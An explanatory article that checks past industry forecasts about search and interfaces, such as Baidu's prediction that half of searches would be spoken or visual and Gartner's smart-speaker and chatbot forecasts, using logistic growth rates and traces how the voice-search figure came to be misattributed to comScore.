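# How well past industry predictions about search and interfaces held up

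## What did the industry predict, and how can a prediction be checked?

An interface is what a person uses to get something out of a computer, such as a browser window, search box, app, voice assistant or chatbot. Since the 1990s, executives, journalists and analyst firms such as Gartner, which sell research and advice about technology markets, have regularly predicted that a new interface would replace an old one. Marketing agencies repeat these predictions, and businesses consider them when deciding whether to build an app or move an advertising budget. Some predictions included a number and a year. When a prediction had neither, a reader must work out what the forecaster was claiming before checking it.

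The oldest prediction examined here concerns push media, software that sends news and entertainment to a screen without waiting for a click. In *PUSH!*, a Wired cover story, Kelly and Wolf (1997) expected it to make the browser obsolete. Anderson and Wolff (2010) wrote in the same magazine, in *The Web Is Dead. Long Live the Internet*, that the Web was in decline and apps were taking its place. In 2014 three executives at the Chinese search company Baidu forecast that speech and pictures would soon make up half of search: chief scientist Andrew Ng, quoted in VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches* (2014); chief executive Robin Li, in a speech summarised in China Internet Watch's *Baidu World 2014* (2014); and finance chief Jennifer Li, in remarks that Cendrowski (2014) reported for Fortune in *Baidu's CFO on the future of search*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,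 described bots (programs that people use by conversing with them) as the new apps in a keynote published as *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016). Gartner (2015) and Gartner (2016) made similar predictions with specific figures, and Gartner (2024) forecast that AI chatbots would reduce the use of search engines.

| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Wolf, Wired | March 1997 | The Web browser "is about to croak" | No date |
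| Yankee Group, an analyst firm, in Kelly and Wolf | 1997 | Push media bring in nearly a third of a projected $19.1 billion in annual internet revenue | Within three years |
| Anderson and Wolff, Wired | August 2010 | The Web is in decline as people move to apps | No date; the decline has already begun |
| Andrew Ng, Baidu, in VentureBeat | September 2014 | 50% of queries use speech or images | In five years |
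| Robin Li, Baidu, in China Internet Watch | 2014 | Voice and images exceed 50% of total searches | In five years |
| Jennifer Li, Baidu, in Cendrowski | November 2014 | Half of internet searches are audio or visual | "Soon" |
| Gartner | October 2015 | Smart agents handle 40% of mobile interactions, and the "postapp era will begin to dominate" | 2020 |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft, in Nadella and Myerson | March 2016 | "Bots are like new applications" | "In the years to come" |
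| Gartner | October 2016 | 20% of brands abandon their mobile apps | 2019 |
| Gartner | October 2016 | 30% of web browsing sessions take place without a screen | 2020 |
| Gartner | February 2024 | Traditional search engine volume drops 25% | 2026 |

Four of the eleven predictions have no usable date, and all four come from magazine writers or executives speaking on stage. Every forecast from an analyst firm has a number and a year. These make the analysts' forecasts easier to check, but they aren't enough on their own.

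### Five claims that headlines merge

Someone who writes that a new technology "is taking over" may mean any of five things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Electric bicycles, for example, became possible when somebody fitted a motor and a battery to a frame and rode it. They became available when shops began selling them. Adoption means that people have started to use them, even if only twice a summer. Share means their part of a total, which might be one bicycle trip in five. Displacement means that use of the new thing reduces use of the old one, as when someone rides an electric bicycle to work instead of their pedal bicycle.

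A new product's growing share is easily mistaken for displacement of the old one. Suppose the people of a town make 1,000 pedal bicycle trips a week, and then some bus passengers buy electric bicycles and make 250 trips a week on them. Electric bicycles now account for a fifth of all bicycle trips, but nobody pedals any less than before, and any trips the electric bicycles replaced were bus trips.

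The predictions in the table differ in which of these claims they make, and several make more than one. Ng's forecast is only about a share, so speech and pictures could reach half of all queries while the number of typed queries kept growing. Kelly and Wolf predicted displacement, but the figure they gave for push media was 1.7 million downloaded copies of PointCast, a program that showed headlines on idle computers. That is evidence of adoption at best, since a person can download a program and never run it. They also wrote that the browser "won't disappear" and would live on inside other programs, which makes it unclear what would have counted as the death of the browser. Gartner's 2015 forecast joins a share (40% of mobile interactions) to a displacement (the "postapp era") as if the first implied the second, but assistants could reach that share while people still used apps, for example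 by asking an assistant to open them.

### What there is to count

A query is one request that a person types, speaks or shows to a search engine or assistant, such as pointing a phone's camera at a handbag to find out who makes it. Search volume is the number of queries people make in a period, whether or not anyone clicks a result. Referral traffic is the visits that reach a website through a link on another service, such as a page of search results. Search volume can grow without referral traffic growing, because someone who asks for the capital of Mongolia can read the answer at the top of the results page without visiting a website. A publisher whose visits are falling therefore cannot tell from that alone whether people are searching less.

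The other distinction is between a share and a level, or absolute amount. A share can fall while the level rises. If a total grows from 10 to 100 and a share of it falls from half to a quarter, the level rises from 5 to 25. Wired's 2010 article had this problem because its chart left out the growth in web traffic over the period. Hypebot's *Hey Chris Anderson, The Web Isn't Dead* (2010) reported that Rob Beschizza of Boing Boing redrew the chart with the growth included, and it showed that the Web, which Wired had called dead, had grown too.

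Gartner's 2024 forecast combines these measures. Its predicted 25% drop in search engine volume is a claim about a level. The same sentence predicts that search marketing will lose "market share" to chatbots, which is a claim about share. The headline names chatbots as the cause, so the forecast as a whole is a claim about displacement. Even if search volume fell by 25%, a checker would still have to show that chatbots caused the drop.

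### Half of which searches, and by when?

Marketers spent years repeating a simpler version of the Baidu forecast, that voice would make up half of all searches by 2020. Nobody can say whether that prediction came true without first settling three things it leaves open, even though it looks precise.

One is the population the prediction covers. Ng said that one in ten Baidu queries already came through speech, so he may have meant only Baidu's queries when he spoke of "50 percent of queries". Jennifer Li's version, as Cendrowski gave it, covered internet searches in general. Brodie Clark, who writes about search marketing, objected that figures from a Chinese search engine describe a different market, where people may prefer speaking to entering Chinese characters on a phone. Half of Baidu's queries, half of China's and half of the world's are separate forecasts, and one could come true without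 the others.

The choice of measure also matters. A 2019 survey by the software company Adobe found that 48% of consumers used voice for general web searches, a figure that Search Engine Land distinguished from the claim about half of searches. Adobe counted people rather than queries. If 48 people in every 100 speak one query in ten, and everyone searches equally often, spoken queries make up less than 5% of the total. Perficient's *Voice Usage Trends* could mislead in a similar way. In that survey, 55% of respondents put voice among their top three ways of looking things up on a phone, but voice still ranked fourth, behind typing into a search app, opening a browser and typing into the phone's own search window. Anyone counting queries must also decide whether "set a timer for ten minutes" is a search.

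The date is also unclear. Five years from September 2014 is September 2019, while "by 2020" could mean the first or last day of that year. The count could cover a day, a month or the whole year.

Forecasters use the term "resolution criterion" for the measurement, source and date that settle whether a forecast came true. For Ng's forecast, the criterion might be that speech and images together make up at least half of all queries Baidu receives in September 2019, according to Baidu's own published count. The source matters as much as the measurement and date because search companies hold the data. If Baidu publishes no such count, the forecast stays unsettled even though the criterion is clear.

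Gartner's forecast for 2026 includes a year and a percentage, but it still needs interpretation before it can be checked. In the press release, Gartner named no baseline year and did not explain whether a query to Google still counts as "traditional" when the reply is generated text. It is also unclear whether the 25% is a fall from an earlier level or from the level search would have reached without chatbots. If search volume would otherwise have grown by 5% a year for two years, a result 25% below that path is only about 17% below the starting level.

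### The adoption curve and the required growth rate

A forecast that passes these tests can still be far-fetched. One way to get a sense of this before the due date is to compare the forecast with how new products usually spread. They tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of people to win over, so their share plotted against time makes an S. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of models of this pattern, traces their use for technologies that replace one another to Edwin Mansfield's 1961 work and to Fisher and Pry's *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971). Fisher and Pry reported that their model fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions "remarkably well".

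The usual S is the logistic curve. If s is the share, its growth at any moment is

ds/dt = r · s · (1 − s)

where r is a constant. Growth depends on s because users spread the habit, and on (1 − s) because only those who have not yet switched can still do so. Dividing the share by the remainder gives the odds: a share of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025), which applies the curve to power generation, points out why this ratio is useful. On a logistic path the odds grow by the same proportion every year, so that on a logarithmic scale they make a straight line with slope r. Two points fix a straight line. A starting share s0 and a forecast share s1 are therefore enough to work out how steep the line has to be:

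r = [ln(s1/(1 − s1)) − ln(s0/(1 − s0))] / years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The result is the required growth rate, which is how much the log odds of a share must rise each year for a forecast to come true.

Suppose electric bicycles account for 4% of a town's bicycle trips today and a consultant forecasts 20% in five years. The odds that a trip is by electric bicycle must rise sixfold, from 0.04/0.96 (about 0.042) to 0.20/0.80 (0.25). The natural logarithm of six is 1.79, so the log-odds must rise by an average of 0.36 a year. At a steady rate, the share would be 4% today, then 5.6%, 7.9%, 10.9%, 14.9% and 20%.

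Suppose the share had doubled from 2% to 4% over the previous three years. The same formula gives 0.24 a year. For the consultant's forecast to come true, the bicycles would have to spread 1.5 times as fast as they have been, so the consultant needs to give a reason for the faster growth, such as a subsidy or a cheaper battery. If the old pace continued, the share would be 12% after five years and would reach 20% after seven and a half.

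If the share of the town's bicycle trips made on electric bicycles rises from 4% to 20% in five years, the logistic curve puts it at 60% after ten. Assuming constant percentage growth would be misleading here, because the same rise is 38% a year, and another five years at that rate would bring the share to 100%.

The formula assumes that a new technology could eventually reach 100% and that its growth follows a logistic curve, and either assumption can fail. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) makes the same kind of assumption about the ceiling, setting it at the whole fleet of passenger cars, which is reasonable for cars. But if hills and prices meant that electric bicycles could never pass 40% of trips, the consultant's forecast would require a growth rate of 0.44 a year, because 20% would already be half the maximum. Some products instead follow a Gompertz curve, on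 which growth peaks earlier and then tails off, so a logistic line fitted to their early years will overshoot. According to *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of road transport, the speed of a logistic curve can be determined only from data that run past its midpoint, when the technology already has half the market and a forecast is of little use.

For these reasons, the required growth rate is better for testing an existing forecast than for making a new one. It shows how fast a share must change for the forecast to come true, and a reader can compare that with how fast the share has been changing. It cannot be calculated for the undated predictions in the table, because there is no number of years to divide by.

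### Scoring a forecast

The simplest way to score a prediction after its due date is as a hit or a miss. But a forecast of 20% counts as a miss whether the actual figure is 19% or 3%, so the score should also include the size of the miss. If the electric share reaches only 12%, the consultant's 20% forecast will have missed by eight percentage points.

The error in date is scored separately. In the same town, the share reaches 20% two and a half years late. That is an expensive mistake for a shop that ordered stock for year five, but it would hardly matter to a council deciding whether to build charging posts to last thirty years. A checker can measure this error only after the predicted event has happened. Until then, a forecaster can claim the forecast was just early, and if it had no date, nobody can ever disprove that claim.

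A forecast is even harder to score when it depends on a condition. In the fuller wording that Clark quotes, Ng's forecast held only "if progress continues at its current rate". If progress had slowed, Ng could fairly have said that the forecast wasn't wrong because its condition hadn't been met. Such a condition is useful only if the forecaster also states the current rate.

None of the eleven predictions in the table came with a probability. Forecasters are well calibrated when events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Testing this takes many forecasts, each with a probability. Gartner's 2016 list has ten predictions, nearly all phrased with a flat "will". A checker could count how many came true, but Gartner did not tell readers how confident it was in them. Six out of ten would be a poor result for a firm that was certain of every prediction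 and a good one for a firm that thought each slightly more likely than not.

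## Did half of all searches become spoken or visual by 2020?

Spoken and visual searches almost certainly did not make up half of all searches by 2020. Andrew Ng's forecast is harder to judge because it may have covered only Baidu's queries, which outsiders cannot count. No search engine publishes complete figures over time for spoken and visual queries, so the available evidence is a few figures that companies chose to announce, some surveys of users, and the arithmetic of the forecast.

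### What Ng said, and how fast people would have had to change

Ng made the forecast in September 2014 at a deep learning meetup in San Francisco. According to VentureBeat, Ng said that in five years Baidu expected "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images", and that one in ten of its queries already came through speech. VentureBeat's account includes neither the condition Clark quotes, "if progress continues at its current rate", nor any other, and it gives no earlier share from which to calculate that rate.

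For the share of spoken queries to rise from 10% to 50% in five years, the odds that a query is spoken had to rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. This requires a logistic growth rate of 0.44 a year, which would take the share from 10% to about 15%, 21%, 29%, 39% and then 50%.

This slightly overstates the required growth rate, because the 10% covered only speech while the 50% included images. If images already made up another 5% of Baidu's queries in 2014, the required rate falls to 0.35 a year. It rises if some queries were never likely to be spoken or photographed. For example, if spoken and visual searches could reach at most 60% of queries, growing from 10% to 50% in five years would require a rate of 0.64 a year.

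At least one interface had grown about that fast. StatCounter, which counts page views across a large sample of websites, put mobile phones at about 8.5% of web use in January 2012, and phones and tablets together at just over half in October 2016. In log-odds, that is a rise of roughly 0.5 a year, or a little less because the first figure leaves out tablets. Ng's forecast was ambitious but not absurd, and the move to phones was well under way in 2014.

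The comparison with phones is less encouraging given why phones spread. People bought them for many purposes, and phones gave them the Web in places where they had no computer, such as on a bus. A spoken query usually competes with a keyboard on the same screen, so it has to be better than typing each time for someone who already knows how to type.

Ng expected the change because he thought speech and images were a more natural way to communicate than text, and his main work at Baidu was making its neural networks more accurate. The implied argument is that people typed because speech recognition made too many errors, and would speak once it improved. Recognition did improve quickly. In November 2015 Baidu announced Deep Speech 2, which could sometimes transcribe snippets of Mandarin more accurately than a person, according to MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2016* (2016).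 If errors had been the only obstacle, the share of spoken queries should have climbed steeply from about then.

### Why Baidu's users had more reason to speak

A shift away from typed search was more likely at Baidu than at Google. Written Chinese has thousands of characters, too many for a phone keyboard. People usually type the sounds in Latin letters, using a system called Pinyin, and the phone offers matching characters. MIT Technology Review reported that many people, especially those over 50, did not know Pinyin. Literacy was also low in many of China's poorer regions, and people who cannot write a query have to speak it.

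Many of China's smartphone users had also never got used to a desktop computer, unlike Americans who had typed into Google for fifteen years. Ng thought this was an advantage because Baidu would not have to retrain them, and they could learn whatever worked best on a phone from the start.

Baidu handled about 70% of China's searches in early 2016, so half of its queries would have been about 35% of the country's. That would still have been weak evidence about searches in the rest of the world. Someone typing English on a phone saves a few seconds by speaking, but loses them if the phone mishears a name. People who applied Baidu's forecast to Google's users assumed that speaking had the same advantage over typing for both companies' users.

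Most spoken queries at Baidu in 2016 were simple, such as questions about tomorrow's weather or pollution levels, although users were starting to ask more complicated questions. This matters for the forecast because early growth may come from the queries that suit speech best. Spoken queries that double at first may not double again when only harder questions remain.

### What companies and surveys counted

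Google's best-known figure dates from May 2016, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the company's developer conference that about 20% of queries in its mobile app on Android phones in the United States were spoken. Marketers often quoted this as a sign that the 50% forecast was on course. To reach half by the end of 2020, the log-odds of a query being spoken would have had to rise by about 0.30 a year, much less than Ng's forecast needed.

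But the 20% left out searches on desktop computers, where few people speak, and searches in phone browsers. If the app carried half of Google's American queries and none of the other half were spoken, the share for all queries was 10%. The rate required to reach half by 2020 from there is 0.48. Google did not publish the share regularly after the announcement, so there is no later comparable figure from which to calculate how fast it was growing.

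Edit, a British marketing agency, estimated how many spoken searches the popular version of the forecast, which it credited to the measurement firm comScore, implied. Google was handling at least 2 trillion searches a year, and Edit projected about 2.4 trillion for 2020, half of which would be 1.2 trillion. Edit did not believe spoken searches would reach that number, mainly because it thought Google lagged behind Microsoft in voice technology. Either many people would have to switch to Bing or Google would have to catch up.

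A stronger reason is that, on Edit's projection, new spoken searches alone could not have made the forecast come true. If as many as a fifth of Google's 2 trillion searches were spoken in 2016, people typed the other 1.6 trillion. For speech to reach half of the projected 2.4 trillion, typed searches would have had to fall to 1.2 trillion, a drop of a quarter in four years.

Surveys in which many people report using voice don't show that the forecast came true, because they count people rather than queries. In Adobe's 2019 survey, 48% of consumers said they used voice for web searches. Even if those people had spoken every query, speech would have made up only 48% of all queries, assuming that everyone searches equally often, and the forecast would still have missed.

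Questions about whether a person has ever used voice search are weaker evidence still. Somebody who tried it once in 2017 still counts as a user in 2020, so the total keeps rising as more people try it, even if most of them go back to typing.

People often used voice assistants for things other than searching. Forrester's *Voice Search Will Eventually Revolutionize Search Marketing*, written while the 50% prediction was circulating, called voice search "incredibly over-hyped". Forrester's research found that people mostly gave assistants commands, such as playing music or turning off the living room lights. When they did ask questions, the subjects were unlikely to be relevant to most brands. Forrester counted looking up traffic as a command, but a search engine might well count it as a query, as Baidu did with questions about the weather. This choice could change voice search's share by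 several percentage points. Forrester still advised marketers to begin preparing for voice search immediately because it expected assistants to become much more sophisticated.

### Browsing without a screen and shopping by voice

Two other forecasts depended on the smart speaker, a loudspeaker with a microphone and a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Echo, which runs Alexa. The stranger one was Gartner's 2016 prediction that 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen by 2020. Gartner argued that speakers would let people use the Web while their hands and eyes were busy, for example when driving or cooking.

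It is unclear what Gartner would have counted as a browsing session without a screen. Companies that measure browsing count the pages that browsers load, and asking a speaker how long to boil an egg loads no page. If only page loads count, browsing without a screen was a tiny part of the total in 2020, limited mostly to people who use software that reads pages aloud. If any question to an assistant counts as a session, the forecast can't be checked without a count of such questions, which no company has published.

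The looser reading still required very fast growth. The Echo had been on general sale in the United States for little more than a year when Gartner made the forecast. If screenless sessions already had a 5% share in October 2016, which is a generous guess, reaching 30% by the end of 2020 would have required a logistic growth rate of 0.50 a year. Starting from 2%, it would have required 0.72. Forrester's description of people asking for music and lights doesn't suggest that speakers were replacing browsing that quickly.

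The other forecast, made by the consultancy OC&C in early 2018, was that shopping by voice would grow from about $2 billion a year to about $40 billion by 2022. Sales would have had to more than double every year to reach that figure.

Later that year the technology news site The Information reported, citing people briefed on Amazon's internal data, that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice so far in 2018. About 90% of those buyers did not try it again. Amazon disputed the figures and said that millions of customers shopped with Alexa. Both claims could be true, since 2% of 50 million owners is a million people, and shopping can include adding items to a shopping list.

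The $40 billion forecast is hard to reconcile with only 2% of owners buying by voice. The United States and Britain together have about 160 million households. If every one had owned a speaker, $40 billion would have meant $250 of spoken purchases per household in a year. If only 2% had bought by voice, each of those households would have had to spend $12,500. The share of buyers could have risen between 2018 and 2022, but it would have needed to rise enormously, and most owners who had bought something by voice had not tried it again.

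Amazon's losses also suggest, though less directly, that voice shopping fell short of OC&C's forecast. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024, from internal documents, that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon sold Echo speakers cheaply because it expected owners to spend money through them later. The loss also covers other devices, including Kindle readers, and a business can lose money even when its customers buy a lot. Still, the loss is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth in voice shopping that OC&C expected, most of which would presumably have gone through Amazon. No company has published a 2022 total that would allow an exact check of the forecast.

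Forecasters expected smart speakers to get people to search by voice. People did buy the speakers, but they used them to set timers and play songs, and kept searching and shopping on their phones.

### One in six, then one in five

Speech and images have since become more useful for searching, because AI systems can now answer a long spoken question or discuss a photograph. Google's recent figures come mostly from AI Mode, the part of its search engine that answers queries with generated text and lets the user ask follow-up questions. Pichai said in *Q4 earnings call*, his remarks on Google's results for the end of 2025, that nearly one in six AI Mode queries used voice or images. By October 2026 the figure was one in five, Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, citing Pichai's remarks on the third quarter.

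The two figures aren't quite comparable because the later one includes documents, and uploading a PDF is neither a spoken nor a visual search. Taken at face value, the rise from one in six to one in five in about nine months is a growth rate of 0.30 a year, which would bring AI Mode to half in 2031. If documents account for just one of the twenty percentage points, the rate drops to 0.21 and the date moves to 2033 or later. The forecast can't be more precise than this because it rests on two rounded figures.

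Google published the most detail in May 2026. Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.* reported that more than one in six AI Mode searches were non-text, and a note at the end said the data covered AI Mode in the United States unless otherwise stated. On the same day, Shivani Mohan, the Google vice president responsible for the research, summarised the finding in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026) as more than one in six "searches in the U.S.", without limiting it to AI Mode. Digital Watch's *Google says AI Mode surpasses one billion monthly users* repeated the broader wording, and PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for advertisers, used both versions in one article.

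By October the figure was being quoted without a country as well. Rijo (2026), in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer*, reported that Mohan said on Google's advertising podcast that "one in every six searches is multimodal", meaning that it uses something other than text. Mohan also gave no period or baseline. An advertiser who took this literally would think that a sixth of all Google searches are made by voice or camera.

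Another number in the May summary supports the narrower wording. Mohan wrote that image searches were growing by more than 40% a month. That is a 57-fold increase over a year, which is possible for a feature that launched a year earlier but not for image searching at Google as a whole. PPC Land had reported growth of 65% over a year for visual searches in July 2025. Even within AI Mode, much of the growth in image queries came from the growth of AI Mode itself, where total queries more than doubled every quarter, or grew by at least 26% a month.

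Estimating the non-text share of all Google searches from the share in AI Mode requires knowing what fraction of searches AI Mode handles and how people search outside it. For example, if AI Mode handled 10% of Google's queries, and 20% of those and 5% of all others were non-text, the share for Google as a whole would be 6.5%. Google has not published the fraction of its queries that AI Mode handles. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users, but a person who opens it once a month counts the same as one who uses it all day.

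AI Mode's users may also differ from other searchers. Their queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, and long questions are tedious to type on a phone, which would raise the spoken share. But many of the people with long questions may be at a computer. A growing non-text share also does not mean that people are typing less, since Pichai said that AI Mode was adding to the total number of queries.

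The figure that comes closest to covering all of Google is for visual searches. According to Kanchwala, Pichai said in October 2026 that Google handled more than 50 billion of them a month, or 600 billion a year. In 2025, Google put its total at more than 5 trillion searches a year. Assuming that Google counts both in the same way, visual searches would be about 12% of the total, or somewhat less if the total has grown. For half of Google's searches to be spoken or visual even now, another 38% would have to be spoken, nearly twice the spoken share that Google announced for its Android app in 2016.

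## How do predictions lose their original source and meaning?

Marketers who repeated the forecast that voice would make up half of all searches by 2020 usually credited it to comScore, an American company that measures internet audiences. comScore never published it. The forecast came from Baidu and covered image searches as well as voice searches. By the end of 2016, writers were repeating it without its original author, its condition or the mention of images. Most people who quoted it had seen only the last document in its sourcing chain, the series of documents that carries a figure from its first statement to the reader.

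### From Baidu to Meeker's slides

On September 3, 2014, two weeks before Ng's talk, Baidu's Robin Li told a company conference in Beijing that voice and picture searches would overtake text within five years, as Gao (2014) reported in *Voice searches poised for huge growth, li says*. The two forecasts are so alike that Ng's was probably a company position rather than his own estimate.

Reports of Ng's forecast differed in wording from the start. VentureBeat quoted him as forecasting "50 percent of queries", but its headline changed this to half of "web searches". BrightEdge, which sells software for search marketing, quoted him as saying "50% of our queries", which would limit the forecast to Baidu. In an interview with the magazine Fast Company, which Adviso's *No, 2020 will not be the year of voice search* (2019) reproduces in part, Ng spoke of "at least 50% of all searches". The condition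 "if progress continues at its current rate" also comes from Fast Company, but it is in the journalist's own sentence, outside the quotation marks, so Ng may have said something like it or the journalist may have added it.

Many Western marketers learned of the forecast from Mary Meeker, an analyst at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins whose annual slides about the internet were widely read. Her *2016 Internet Trends Report* (Meeker, 2016) put the forecast at the end of a timeline of voice search. According to Search Engine Watch's *What does Meeker's Internet Trends report tell us about voice search?* (2016), Meeker credited Ng and kept the reference to images, but left out the condition and changed "in five years" to 2020. The timeline's other entries included figures from Siri, Google, Bing and Amazon's Echo, which made a Baidu forecast look like the next step for American search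 engines.

The audience had little time to study the slide, because Meeker got through 213 in almost half an hour, or about one every eight seconds, according to Search Engine Journal's *Mary Meeker's 2016 Internet Trends Report* (2016). Cisco's *A Millennial on Meeker's Trends* credited Ng and gave the date as 2020. But the technology site Recode, in a takeaway that Price (2016) quoted in *Reference*, didn't name the forecaster and wrote that images or speech would make up half of searches "in five years". Search Engine Journal also put it five years away. A reader in June 2016 would have taken that to mean 2021, although Ng's five years ended in September 2019.

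By July, *Search marketing gets soul* (Homewood, 2016), an article in the Australian trade magazine AdNews, was crediting Meeker with the prediction that half of searches would be "audio and visual by 2020". The misattribution mattered because Meeker was only quoting Ng, who worked for a search company and could see its data.

### How comScore got the credit

The comScore version appeared about five weeks before Meeker's report, so it did not come from Meeker's slides. In April 2016, the advertising magazine Campaign published an article by Christi Olson, who worked for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Olson wrote that, according to comScore, half of all searches would be voice searches by 2020. In the text, reprinted in Bizibl's *Just say it*, Olson names no specific comScore report and mentions neither images nor Ng. Nobody has shown where Olson got the figure. Both the figure and the date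 match Ng's forecast, so the claim is probably a garbled copy of it, perhaps one that Olson heard from somebody else.

The two versions soon merged. In October, Impression's *Bing* (2016) described a conference at which James Murray, also of Bing, said that half of searches would be by voice by 2020, and credited both comScore and Meeker. Meeker was quoting Ng and had included images, and comScore had forecast nothing, so the two sources only appeared to agree. Murray then discussed visual search as a separate development, apparently unaware that it was part of the 50%.

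The figure then spread by word of mouth as well as in print. The agency Edit took it from a tweet about a conference in November 2016, which credited comScore via another Twitter user. ITPro's *The rise of voice search in 2017* compared it with Gartner's forecast that 30% of browsing sessions would take place without a screen, and called comScore "a little more optimistic", as if the two firms had studied the same question. The article also reported, as a figure from Google, that only 12% of searches across all platforms were spoken. Reaching half in three years would have required the log odds to rise by 0.66 a year, much faster than Ng's forecast had needed, but the article did not mention the gap.

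Other writers made Ng's estimate seem better supported than it was by attributing it to comScore. iProspect's *Digital assistants*, an agency report produced with Bing, printed it as a key point with comScore's name beside it. Stewart (2019), in *Speaking up*, attributed it to "research from comScore", and the survey firm YouGov attributed it to "a report by ComScore". Stewart also quoted Ollie Deane, an executive at the radio group Global, which sold audio advertising. Deane used the estimate to argue for the value of audio, reasoning that if comScore was right, "the sound of a brand has never been more important".

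### What happened after comScore denied it

In late 2019 SISTRIX, a company that sells search analysis software, looked for the figure in comScore's presentation *The Future of Voice* and did not find it. In January 2020 Brodie Clark emailed comScore, which replied that it had not published the prediction and that Ng had made it in 2014. When Clark asked what comScore had done to fix the problem, it answered, "We explain whenever anyone asks," but it did not reply when Clark asked what it had done without being asked.

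Clark published all this on a blog, but the figure kept circulating. In October 2022, nearly two years after the forecast's due date, The Webmaster's *12 Useful Voice Search Statistics* (2022) still attributed to comScore the forecast that half of all searches "will be voice searches by 2020". KommandoTech's *41 Voice Search Statistics You Need to Hear in 2026* names Ng as the origin of the forecast but still labels the statistic "Comscore".

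The 2019 paper *Voice Search and Typed Search Performance Comparison on Baidu Search System* also repeats the claim that half of searches will be spoken. It studies Baidu's own search engine, but its source for the claim is a Western marketing article called "Voice Search Trends: You Need To Stop Talking And Start Listening". The forecast originally came from Baidu's executives, and it counted image searches as well as spoken ones.

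*Towards Using Voice for Hedonic Shopping Motivations* (Behrooz, Kolari and colleagues, 2025) cited Campaign for the forecast that "more than half of all web searches" would be by voice by 2020. The paper was written for a workshop in March 2020 and appeared online in February 2025 with the forecast still in it. The wording had changed from "half" to "more than half", and the paper didn't mention comScore. A reader who looked up the reference would find that Olson credited comScore, and would have to check further to learn that comScore had published no such forecast. The paper's results don't depend on the figure, which was there to make voice shopping seem worth studying. The same page cites a study in which purchases made up only 0.3% of commands to smart speakers.

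### Corrections with errors of their own

Some people who corrected the figure made a new mistake. Adviso, a Canadian agency, wrote that the forecast was "specific to the Chinese market and Baidu", just after quoting Ng on "all searches". BrightEdge's quotation supports Adviso's reading, and Fast Company's contradicts it. Ng's starting figure of 10% came from Baidu, but the scope of the forecast is unclear.

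Clark quoted the Fast Company passage with Ng's name underneath, which attributed the journalist's condition to Ng. SISTRIX, while complaining about bad sourcing, wrote that Pichai had announced in 2016 that 20% of "all US searches" were by voice. Pichai's figure covered only Google's app on Android phones.

Adviso and Clark both describe Ng as Baidu's former "Chief Data Scientist", but his title was chief scientist. Two writers are unlikely to make that mistake independently, so one probably copied the other, or both copied a third page. Their agreement about the forecast therefore counts as one piece of evidence, not two.

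### From search volume to traffic

Gartner's forecast for 2026 changed meaning in the week it was published. In its press release of February 2024, Gartner predicted that "traditional search engine volume" would drop 25%. MediaPost's *Traditional Search Forecast To Fall 25% By 2026* mentioned only search in its headline, but its first sentence applied the 25% to search volume "and traffic to publisher sites".

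Search volume and referral traffic are different measures, because people who search as often as before may click fewer links. If referral traffic fell by a quarter while search volume stayed the same, a publisher who had read MediaPost would think Gartner's forecast had come true, but someone who had read the press release would think it had not come true yet.

Gartner may have contributed to the confusion. In December 2023 it published a separate forecast that brands' "organic" search traffic, meaning visits from unpaid search results, would fall by 50% or more by 2028. A marketer who remembered both forecasts could easily mistake the one with the nearer date for a forecast about traffic. The two need separate checks because traffic can fall when Google answers questions on its own page, even if nobody leaves Google for a chatbot.

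### Lunch on TikTok

In July 2022, Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge of search, said at a Fortune magazine conference that in Google's studies "almost 40% of young people, when they're looking for a place for lunch", went to TikTok or Instagram instead of Google Maps or Search. When TechCrunch, a technology news site, asked about the figure, Google said it came from an internal survey of American users aged 18 to 24. Google did not release the questions or the number of respondents.

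Marketers shortened this to a claim that 40% of Generation Z preferred TikTok to Google for search. In September the New York Times published an article headlined *For Gen Z, TikTok Is the New Search Engine*. Both left out that the original remark was about choosing where to have lunch, and so lost most of its meaning. Someone who picks a café from a video may still use Google for train times, symptoms and homework.

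A rough calculation shows how much the word "lunch" matters. Suppose choosing somewhere to eat accounts for 5% of young people's queries, and 40% of young people now make all of those queries on TikTok or Instagram. If everyone searches equally often, Google would have lost 2% of young people's queries. The 5% is only an illustration, but no plausible share for lunch would bring the loss near 40%.

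Raghavan's remark is still some evidence, because Google had reason to watch young users closely and an executive publicly admitted that many of them had found another way to do a common task. But the remark describes one survey at one time, so it can't show whether the habit was growing. It also doesn't establish whether these people had ever used Google to choose a restaurant, so it can't show that TikTok displaced Google.

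### Ninety-five percent of pilots

In August 2025 Fortune ran an article headlined *MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*. A pilot is a small trial a company runs before deciding whether to use a technology widely. The report was *The GenAI Divide* by Aditya Challapally and three colleagues, released in July by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. It drew on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations, and survey answers from 153 senior managers at four industry conferences.

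*The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025* opens with the claim that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The number comes from a chart of what happened to AI tools built for a particular task. Of every 100 organizations, 60 had evaluated such a tool, 20 had piloted one and 5 had successfully put one into full use. So 95 had not succeeded, but 80 of those had never run a pilot. Of the 20 that had, 15 failed, or 75%.

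Challapally and colleagues were partly responsible for the headline, because elsewhere in the report they wrote of "5% of integrated AI pilots" succeeding, as if the 5% were a share of pilots. They also gave a much higher figure for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organizations said they had deployed, but the headline covered both these chatbots and integrated tools.

The study counted a tool as a success if users or executives said it had brought a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. A pilot that had benefits could therefore count as a failure if nobody had measured them. An enthusiastic manager's word could be enough to make a tool count as a success, since the figures came from interviews and not from company accounts.

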